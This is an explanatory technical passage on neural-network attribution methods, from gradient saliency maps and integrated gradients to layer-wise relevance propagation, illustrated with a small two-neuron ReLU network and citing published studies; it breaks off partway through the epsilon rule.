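# Saliency maps and Shapley-value attribution, from a network's inputs down to its individual neurons

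## What an attribution score measures, with a two-neuron example

An attribution method explains one output of a neural network for a given input. It gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. In an image classifier the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. In a language model the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments in its text input. The same idea applies inside the network, where the parts are hidden neurons.

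*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses of these scores, including debugging models, studying how a molecule's structure affects its activity, and correcting COVID-19 detectors that relied on shortcuts in their data. It also shows the results of nine popular methods on one photograph of a bird. Each map is supposed to mark the pixels that matter for the label "bird", but the maps differ markedly. One reason for such disagreement is that "how much did this part contribute?" has more than one precise meaning.

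### Layers, neurons and gradients

A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant (the bias), passed through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the multipliers in the sum, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay the same for every input.

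A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and attribution would be easy because each input's contribution would be its weight times its value.

The lists between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each entry in them is a neuron. The value that a neuron takes on a particular input is its activation. Many image networks also use convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three pixels by three, that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every location. One set of weights therefore produces a map of activations, so people who score the parts of an image network often treat the filter as a single unit.

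The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes it by passing derivatives backward from the output, layer by layer. One backward pass gives the output's derivative with respect to every input and every hidden neuron. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its incoming sum is positive and 0 when the sum is negative.

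### The example network

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show where the main attribution methods part ways:

h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

f = 1 − h1 + h2

The input to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 2, and the reference point is x1 = 0, x2 = 0. On (1, 2), the sum inside h1 is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The sum inside h2 is 2 − 1 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. On (0, 0), the sum inside h1 is 1 and the sum inside h2 is 0, so the output is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

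| | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| f | 0 | 2 |

Between the two points, h1 switches off, h2 switches on, and the output rises by 2. Each method in the following chapters assigns scores to x1 and x2, or to h1 and h2, to explain that rise or some other feature of the same function.

### Three things a score might mean

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network F, an input x and a reference input x′ as a list of numbers (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x). The definition does not specify how to measure "contribution", and there are at least three ways to do so.

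One reading of an attribution score is sensitivity, meaning how fast the output would change if the part changed slightly. The gradient gives this rate, but only very close to the given input.

Another is removal, which means running the network again with the part missing or replaced. The score is the difference between the original output and the new one.

The third reading divides the change in the output, from its reference value to its present value, among the parts. Deng and colleagues find all three ideas among the theoretical justifications that researchers have offered for attribution methods, and call them local sensitivity, input intervention and effect allocation. They add a fourth, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and uses that model's coefficients as scores.

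When parts work together, scoring each part by the effect of removing it can give different results from dividing the total effect among the parts. If a door opens only when two people turn two keys, removing either key keeps it shut, so the removal test gives each key full credit and the scores add up to two openings. If either key is enough, removing one makes no difference, so both scores are zero even though the door opens. The removal test is not wrong in either case, but it measures the effect of removing one part at a time, so its scores need not add up to the total.

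Deng and colleagues write a network's output as the sum of its reference value, an independent effect for each variable, and an interaction effect for each group of variables that act jointly. Removing one variable eliminates every interaction it belongs to, so each member of a group gets a removal score that includes the group's full interaction effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead splits each interaction effect equally among the group's members.

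### Baselines and ablation

Two of the three readings need a state in which the part is "not there". Researchers represent that state with a baseline, a reference value against which they measure the part's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by analogy with blame: when people hold something responsible for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network has no built-in way to represent absence. An image classifier, for example, needs a number for every pixel, so researchers substitute something such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an uninformative input on which the model's score is close to zero. Other methods draw replacement values from real data and average over them.

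The choice of baseline helps determine what the scores explain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, using pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". If the second is the baseline for the first, whatever the two have in common cancels, and the scores cover little besides grammatical number. With a baseline of zero, the scores also cover everything that makes the model expect a verb there at all.

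Removing a hidden neuron is called ablation. The researcher overwrites the neuron's activation, runs the rest of the network as usual, and records the change in the output. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with the neuron's average over a dataset, and counterfactual ablation with its value on another chosen input. Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation to test which neurons matter. Zero ablation is simpler, but it may put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

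These options can disagree completely. In the example network, the neuron h1 is already 0 on the input (1, 2), so zero ablation does nothing to it, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that h1 is irrelevant. Replacing h1 with its value from the reference input, which is 1, does change the output. Part of the rise in f from 0 to 2 came from h1 falling from 1 to 0, which zero ablation cannot detect.

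### Saturation

The same neuron illustrates the best-known weakness of sensitivity as a measure of contribution. The activation of h1 falls to 0 once x1 + x2 reaches 1, and at the input the sum is 3, so small changes to either number leave h1 at 0. Setting one of them to zero also leaves h1 at 0, because the sum is still 2 without x1 and 1 without x2. The activation returns to 1 only when both inputs are set to zero.

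This is saturation, in which a small change to a part has no effect although removing the part, alone or with others, would. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term for the flattening of a model's output around the input. h1 is adapted from a one-variable example by Sundararajan and colleagues, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. As *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, methods that rely on the gradient at the input can therefore give an important feature a score of zero.

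### The summing property

If scores are meant as shares of the output, they should add up to the output minus the baseline output. This requirement is called the summing property. In the example that difference is 2, so a method with this property must give x1 and x2 scores that total 2. If it scores the hidden layer, the scores for h1 and h2 must also total 2.

The property has many names, which makes the literature harder to read. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness. It is called local accuracy in work that treats explanations as simple additive models, and efficiency in game theory. Papers on DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backward through the layers, use summation-to-delta, and papers on the related layer-wise relevance propagation use conservation. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for the conservation of the total score from layer to layer, but in the same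 paper they also use it for something unrelated, how much of a behaviour survives when they ablate the circuit, the small set of neurons supposed to produce it.

How much the property matters depends on the use. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit data. The premium itself has consequences, so an explanation that accounts for only half of it would be a poor one. An exact total matters less when a model merely picks the most likely label. A correct total also doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. In the example, scores of 2 and 0 satisfy the property, and so do 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

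### Faithfulness

People want attribution scores to be faithful as well as to add up correctly. Faithful scores match what the network does when someone changes the scored parts. If a method ranks one neuron far above another, ablating the first should generally change the network's output more.

This is a working definition, and Deng and colleagues report that no formal one is generally accepted. Nobody has an independent record of the true contributions to check the scores against. Theorists' proposed criteria can identify a bad method, such as one whose map barely changes when the network's weights do, but a method that meets them all could still be wrong.

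An obvious way to test an attribution method is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the prediction falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the prediction could fall just because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the altered data, so they turned to axioms. Their conclusion is too pessimistic in general, because replacing a neuron's activation with its mean is much less unusual than blanking out a patch of an image. But every ablation has this problem to some degree.

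### From two neurons to 458,752

Most recent work at the level of single neurons concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a long vector. That vector then travels through the network as the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds something. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the state after block i at a given token position is

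r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the block's attention layer and m(i) the output of its MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron).

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. The neurons of a transformer are the entries of that longer list, after the nonlinearity and before the projection. Because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, the entries are natural units to study, unlike the coordinates of the projected output. An entry may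 still not stand for one recognisable concept, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, a phenomenon called superposition.

At the end, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called an output logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Attribution explains a single output, so researchers usually pick one logit or the difference between two. For the sentence about the parents, Arora and colleagues take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

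Their main test model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, is small by present standards. It has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in all. Thông T. Nguyễn's post *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* gives the same dimensions for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. The same neuron can play different roles on different words, so Arora and colleagues treat it as a separate unit at each token position. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore has nearly 46 million units to score.

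Ablating the neurons one at a time would take one model run for each. It would also miss cases where two neurons back each other up, like the two keys that each open the door, and a single token position has about 105 billion pairs to test. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every unit in one backward pass. This saves so much computation that gradients are attractive, even though saturation can make a gradient taken at the input close to zero for a neuron that matters.

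## Saliency from gradients and integrated gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned a single backward pass into a saliency map for an image classifier. They began with a case that needs no special method. If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any particular image I0 it behaves almost like one:

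S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S(I) is the class score, w is its gradient with respect to the pixels at I0, and b is a constant. The entries of w take the place of the weights.

To make the map, the researcher runs the image through the network, chooses a class, and backpropagates its score to the pixels. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They used the raw class score instead of the output probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They then averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

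They also used the maps to find objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. They took pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as samples of the object's colours and pixels in the bottom 30% as samples of the background, and a standard segmentation program used both to draw an outline. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner, which had trained on labelled boxes. Their own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%. So large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. The contest result is weaker evidence about why the network chose its label, and some of the accuracy came from the colour segmentation.

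In the example network, h1 is off at the input (1, 2), so near that point the network computes f = 1 − x1 + x2, which has gradient (−1, 1). A map of absolute gradient values would show x1 and x2 as equally bright, although raising x1 lowers the output and raising x2 increases it.

### Gradient times input

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with an input, which is different from how much that input contributed. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its value, which suggests multiplying the gradient by the input. For the example, this gives −1 × 1 = −1 for x1 and 1 × 2 = 2 for x2. These scores add up to 1, but the output rose by 2.

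The missing 1 is the amount h1 added by switching off. Gradient times input accounts only for the 1 that h2 added by switching on. At (1, 2) the derivative of h1's ReLU is zero, so the backward pass sends nothing through h1. Its contribution is in the constant term of the local formula 1 − x1 + x2, which gradient times input does not attribute to any input.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, whatever its gradient is. Many networks encode black as 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the map can never highlight the ball. They also warn that the multiplied maps look sharper partly because the photograph is sharp. An edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has none there.

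### Why gradient maps look noisy

The gradient map of a deep image network usually looks like scattered dots that only roughly follow the object. Smilkov and colleagues note that the map may be accurate, because the network may really depend on scattered pixels. But they conjecture that the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes in the input, so its value at any one image is partly an accident.

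Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, supply a mechanism for noisy gradients, although they were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not how to explain them. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, gave them random starting weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

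This happens because different inputs activate different sets of ReLUs. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from input to output that run through active neurons, with each path adding the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that any one input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of them active in common, so half the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. A path through L layers needs an active neuron in every layer, so only a fraction 1/2^L of the paths active for one input are also active for the other. They prove that the correlation between the two derivatives shrinks at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

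Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are much less affected. For a residual network of 100 layers with the usual normalisation, the same analysis predicts a correlation of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how strongly the designer scales down each layer's output. A transformer's residual stream is also a skip connection, but the paper does not analyse transformers.

All of this holds for networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Smilkov and colleagues gave a smaller demonstration on a trained network. They moved one image a tiny distance in a random direction and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly, yet the derivative changed substantially. Because this covers only one pixel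 in one image, it illustrates the conjecture but does not settle it.

### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

If the derivative at one point partly reflects chance local variation, an average over nearby points should be steadier. SmoothGrad, proposed by Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values. The maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies.

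Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and of integrated gradients. They judged by eye, as was normal at the time, and acknowledged that nobody had a way to measure the quality of a map. *SmoothGrad* also reports that a few pixels have gradients far above the rest, and that the map may come out almost entirely black unless the researcher caps these values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

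The averaging also adds some noise to the map, because the random noise added to the image pushes many pixels outside the valid range of values, where the network was never trained. An experiment in *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimated that this extra noise makes up about 12.6% of almost every SmoothGrad map.

Smoothing also doesn't help with saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach beyond the saturated region. In the example, h1 switches back on only where x1 + x2 drops below 1, about 1.4 units from (1, 2). With a standard deviation of 0.2, practically every noisy copy has h1 off and h2 on, so the averaged gradient is still (−1, 1) and misses the effect of h1.

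Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) as a variant of the earlier deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. Both methods pass a signal back through the weights as ordinary backpropagation does, but the three differ at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through if the neuron was active on the forward pass, while DeconvNet lets it through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions, so it discards negative signals, which indicate that a neuron's activity lowered the score (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

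The maps are much crisper, but they are no longer gradients. At the input (0.1, 0.2) of the example network, both hidden neurons are on, the function is locally f = 2 × x2, and the true gradient is (0, 2). Guided backpropagation discards the −1 that arrives at h1 and returns (−1, 1). The −1 for x1 implies that raising x1 lowers the output, but x1 has no local effect there.

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was the worst at separating two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog. Deng and colleagues cite a later proof by Nie and others that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation essentially recover the input image and do not reflect the network's decision. This fits how these maps behave when researchers randomise the network's weights, a test used to evaluate heatmaps.

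Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by not scoring pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of location but each filter responds to something larger than an edge. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the image forward and save the map of activations of every filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate the class score to that layer, and average the gradient of each filter over all locations. This gives one weight per filter.
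3. At every location, add up the filters' activations, each times its weight, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If the last layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map can show that the class evidence lies around the dog's head, but not which pixels of the head. A shorter paper on the method, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), combines the coarse map with guided backpropagation to recover fine detail. In its user studies, people without training could use the combined maps to pick out the stronger of two networks that made identical predictions. The maps were therefore useful to people, although their fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which has since lost much of its credibility.

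The idea has also been adapted to language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) scores a token by weighting each coordinate of the information that an attention layer copies from it by the gradient of the next token's logit, summing the results, and setting negative totals to zero. In the paper's tests, the method did well at finding tokens whose removal changes the prediction, but no method was consistently best when the high-scoring tokens were kept and the rest removed.

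### Integrated gradients

A steadier gradient and a coarser map both miss the contribution of h1 because they still depend on derivatives at or near the input. Recovering it requires derivatives at points where h1 is still on. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, obtains these derivatives by moving the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x and collecting gradients along the way.

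The formula follows from ordinary calculus. Let α run from 0 to 1 and write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the network's output at the corresponding point on the line. At α = 0 this is the baseline output and at α = 1 it is the actual output. The total change is the integral of the slope:

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫ g′(α) dα, from α = 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the slope at each point is a sum with one term for each input, namely the derivative with respect to that input times how far the input moves:

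g′(α) = Σi (xi − xi′) × ∂F/∂xi

Putting the sum into the integral and swapping their order splits the total change into one piece per input. That piece is the integrated gradient:

IGi = (xi − xi′) × ∫ ∂F/∂xi dα

where the derivative is taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). So the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output by construction, and the derivation is at the same time the proof of the summing property. A ReLU network has corners where the derivative does not exist, but the line normally crosses them at isolated points, which add nothing to an integral.

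In the example the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points (α, 2α). The sum inside h1 is 1 − 3α, so h1 is on until α = 1/3 and off afterwards. The sum inside h2 is α, so h2 is on all the way. While both neurons are on, the gradient is (0, 2). After h1 switches off it is (−1, 1). The averages over the line are

x1: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−1) = −2/3

x2: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3

Multiplying by the distances moved, 1 and 2, gives scores of −2/3 and 8/3, which add up to 2, as they should. Gradient times input missed the change of 1 that came from the first third of the line, where h1 fell from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients assigns most of that change to x2, which moved twice as far as x1.

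In practice, a sum approximates the integral. With m steps, one computes the gradient at the points k/m of the way along the line, for k = 1 to m, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in the input. One step gives gradient times input, since the only point is the input itself. Ten steps give attributions of (−0.7, 2.6), which add up to 1.9. A hundred steps give (−0.67, 2.66), which add up to 1.99.

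Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on several kinds of network, and their most convincing results are the faults it exposed. In a chemistry network, some atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully mix information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. Both findings could be checked by reading the architecture or the training data, without trusting the scores.

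### The axioms and the choice of path

Calculus shows that integrated gradients add up correctly, but it does not show that they are the right way to divide the total. Other lines from the baseline to the input give other scores that also add up. In the example, one could raise x1 from 0 to 1 first and x2 afterwards. The output goes from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so the scores are (1, 1). If x2 goes first, the output climbs to 3 and then drops to 2, and the scores are (−1, 3). The same network, input and baseline give x1 a positive or a negative score, depending on the route. (Averaging over every such order gives the Shapley value, which has a literature of its own.)

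Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line by means of axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one part only, and the outputs differ, that part gets a score other than zero. A part that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they are built.
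- Linearity: if one network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- The summing property.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails on sensitivity because of saturation. Some methods that pass scores backward in discrete jumps, such as DeepLIFT, fail on implementation invariance. Leaving symmetry aside, the straight line and the two zigzag routes meet every condition, and a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on sharing the costs of a joint project implies that only methods of this type do. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single route that always treats symmetric inputs alike. Economists had known the straight-line method since 1974 as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing.

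Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have published counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and offer four repaired versions. In each version, integrated gradients is the only method in a specified class that satisfies a given set of axioms. One version keeps linearity, the summing property and the zero score for ignored inputs, and adds a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity.

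The repairs make the mathematics sound, but a reader still has to accept the axioms, which do not always match intuition. Take the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2, even though the output would have stayed at 0 if x2 had stayed at 0. The Shapley rule gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply this example, consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

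### What the baseline changes

The axioms don't specify which baseline to use, and this choice can matter more than anything else in the method. Every score contains the factor xi − xi′, so a part of the input that has the same value in the baseline gets exactly zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero even if the network relies on it, so the black ball is again missing from the map. With a white baseline, the ball would reappear, but the white background would score zero.

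If the output at the baseline is near zero, the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal. Without this condition, the baseline could be a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and the resulting map would include traces of the alteration. For photographs, a black image and an image of pure noise both meet the condition, and they prefer black partly because edges look cleaner with it. For text, they replace each word with the zero vector, which matches no real word. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

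The example network shows how much hangs on this choice. These are the integrated gradients for the input (1, 2), where the output is 2, against three different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2/3 | 8/3 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 4/3 | −5/9 | 11/9 | 2/3 |

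All the rows are correct, but they explain different changes. The second row explains why the output is 2 rather than 3, and x2 did not change, so it cannot be part of the reason.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) respond in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* by averaging over many baselines, as in the last row of the table. Their method, expected gradients, takes its baselines from the training data. A black pixel can then get a nonzero score, since most other images are not black at that spot. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, which in the table is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

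Computing a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so Erion and colleagues repeatedly draw a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1, compute one gradient at x′ + α(x − x′), and multiply it by x − x′. The average of these products approaches the exact answer as the number of draws grows. With only a few draws, the estimate is rough and the summing property holds only approximately.

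Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark measures, all computed on synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored better on 17, but the margins were small. On one typical measure it scored 3.73 against 3.67 for integrated gradients, while the plain gradient scored 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. They report a very low p-value, but the test treats the 18 measures as independent even though they all come from the same synthetic benchmark. The safer reading is that both methods are far better than the plain gradient on this kind of data, and that averaging over baselines helps a little.

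They mainly wanted speed so that they could use the scores during training. They added a penalty that pushes neighbouring pixels towards similar scores, and they could apply it with one random draw per example at each training step. The resulting networks had smoother maps and handled noisy images better, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

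Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which examples to use. Using baselines from all the training images shows what sets this image apart from a typical one, while using only images of dogs would show what sets it apart from a dog. The straight line from each baseline to the image also passes through blends that look like neither photograph, and the gradients at those blends count as much as any others.

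### Numerical error and the number of steps

Integrated gradients requires choosing m, the number of steps used to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true change in the network's output. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was strongly nonlinear. They advise checking the sum each time and adding steps if it is off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) justifies this check by proving that the gap between the sum and the true change equals the numerical error of the integral along the line.

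However, this check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out. A stricter check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, uses both checks. Four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in a temperature forecast, and the recommended setting is eight. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to whole paths through an image network and compares each path's score with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the typical error was at least a hundred times smaller than the typical score. The total was already within 1% at eight steps, the smallest number tried.

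Adding steps shrinks the gap at a predictable rate. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which studies a variant of the method, found in a synthetic test that doubling the steps roughly halved the gap. The example network shows the same trend, with a gap of 0.1 at ten steps and 0.01 at a hundred. On a gene-expression dataset with 6,941 features, the same paper measured a median gap of about 0.003 for ordinary integrated gradients, but the largest gap was some 200,000 times the smallest. A number of steps that works for most inputs can therefore fail on a few, so it is worth checking the gap for each input.

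Language models seem to need more gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a language model's uncertainty by integrating from 128 reference prompts, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier trial runs and diagnostics. Using 2,048 points for every prompt would have taken 262,144, but nobody ran that calculation, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

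In a ReLU network with no bias terms, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, so a single step gives the exact result. This is because doubling the input doubles the output, which makes the gradient the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. The example lacks this property because of the bias of 1 inside h1. Standard language models use smoother nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation layers, none of which have this property, so the two methods can disagree for them.

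Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested both on six language models with one to four billion parameters. For each prompt, they ranked the tokens by attribution score, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means the method had found tokens the model depended on. They ran the test on two datasets, one of passages whose last word depends on distant context and one of German-to-English translation, for twelve comparisons in total.

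Gradient times input was better in six of the twelve, integrated gradients was better in one, and in the other five the results were within 0.01 of each other. Some differences were large. On the long-context passages with Google's Gemma-3 1B, the fall was 1.56 for gradient times input and 0.69 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.42 for random tokens. Integrated gradients was better only with the four-billion-parameter Gemma on translation, where it was the best of all the methods in the study, including the new ones Liu and colleagues propose.

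The integrated gradients in this comparison used only 20 points, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested for simpler networks, so numerical error may explain part of the gap. The straight path from zero to a word's vector may explain another part, because the points in between don't correspond to words, and the model's gradients there may have little to do with how it processes the actual sentence. The test does not separate these causes, and using more points would fix only the numerical error.

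Liu and colleagues timed one forward pass at 0.069 seconds and one backward pass at 0.027 seconds for an example prompt on a workstation graphics card. Gradient times input needs one of each. At the same speed, integrated gradients with 512 points would take about 49 seconds for a single predicted token if the points were run one at a time.

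## Rules that pass relevance backward layer by layer

Integrated gradients recovers the contribution of h1, but it needs a backward pass for every point on the line. Another family of methods needs only one backward pass, which carries shares of the output instead of derivatives. A fixed rule for each kind of layer divides the shares among that layer's inputs. Most of these rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Guided backpropagation also alters the backward pass, but its scores have no fixed total.

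### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to score how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision. The method treats the output as relevance to be distributed, so a class score of 2 gives 2 units. Starting at the output, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to that neuron's value, and continues layer by layer to the input.

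The relevance in every layer then adds up to the same total. The summing property therefore holds at each layer, and one backward pass scores the hidden neurons as well as the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP this way, stopping the pass partway through a transformer to get the relevance of each attention head.

Suppose neuron j computes the sum zj = Σi xi wij + bj, where wij is the weight from input i and bj is the bias. Input i contributes xi wij to that sum, so the basic rule is

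Ri = Σj (xi wij / zj) × Rj

where Rj is the relevance of neuron j. An activation function such as the ReLU has only one input, so all the relevance passes straight through it.

In the example network at (1, 2), relevance starts as 2 units at f. The value of f is the sum of 1 from the constant, 0 from h1 and 1 from h2, so the constant keeps one unit, h1 gets none and h2 gets the other. The sum inside h2 is −1 from x1 plus 2 from x2, so x1 scores −1 and x2 scores 2.

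The inputs' relevances add up to 1, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias term. Bach and colleagues count a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always one, and under that convention the relevances add up to the full output. But the inputs alone account for only half of it.

Gradient times input gave the same scores, (−1, 2). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, report that the original LRP rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor. If c is a neuron's relevance divided by its activation, the basic rule becomes ci = Σj wij cj, which is how backpropagation passes derivatives through a weighted sum. At an activation function, c is multiplied by the function's output divided by its input, which for a ReLU equals the derivative. In a ReLU network, the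 basic rule therefore suffers from saturation just as the gradient does.

### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule divides by zj, which causes trouble when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If one input contributes 100 and another −99.99, the sum is 0.01, and a single unit of relevance turns into scores of 10,000 and −9,999. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as zj:

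Ri = Σj xi wij / (zj + ε sign(zj)) × Rj

With ε = 0.1, the two scores shrink to about 909 and −909. However, ε absorbs some relevance at every layer. In the example network, the same ε gives scores of −0.87 and 1.73, which add up to 0.87.

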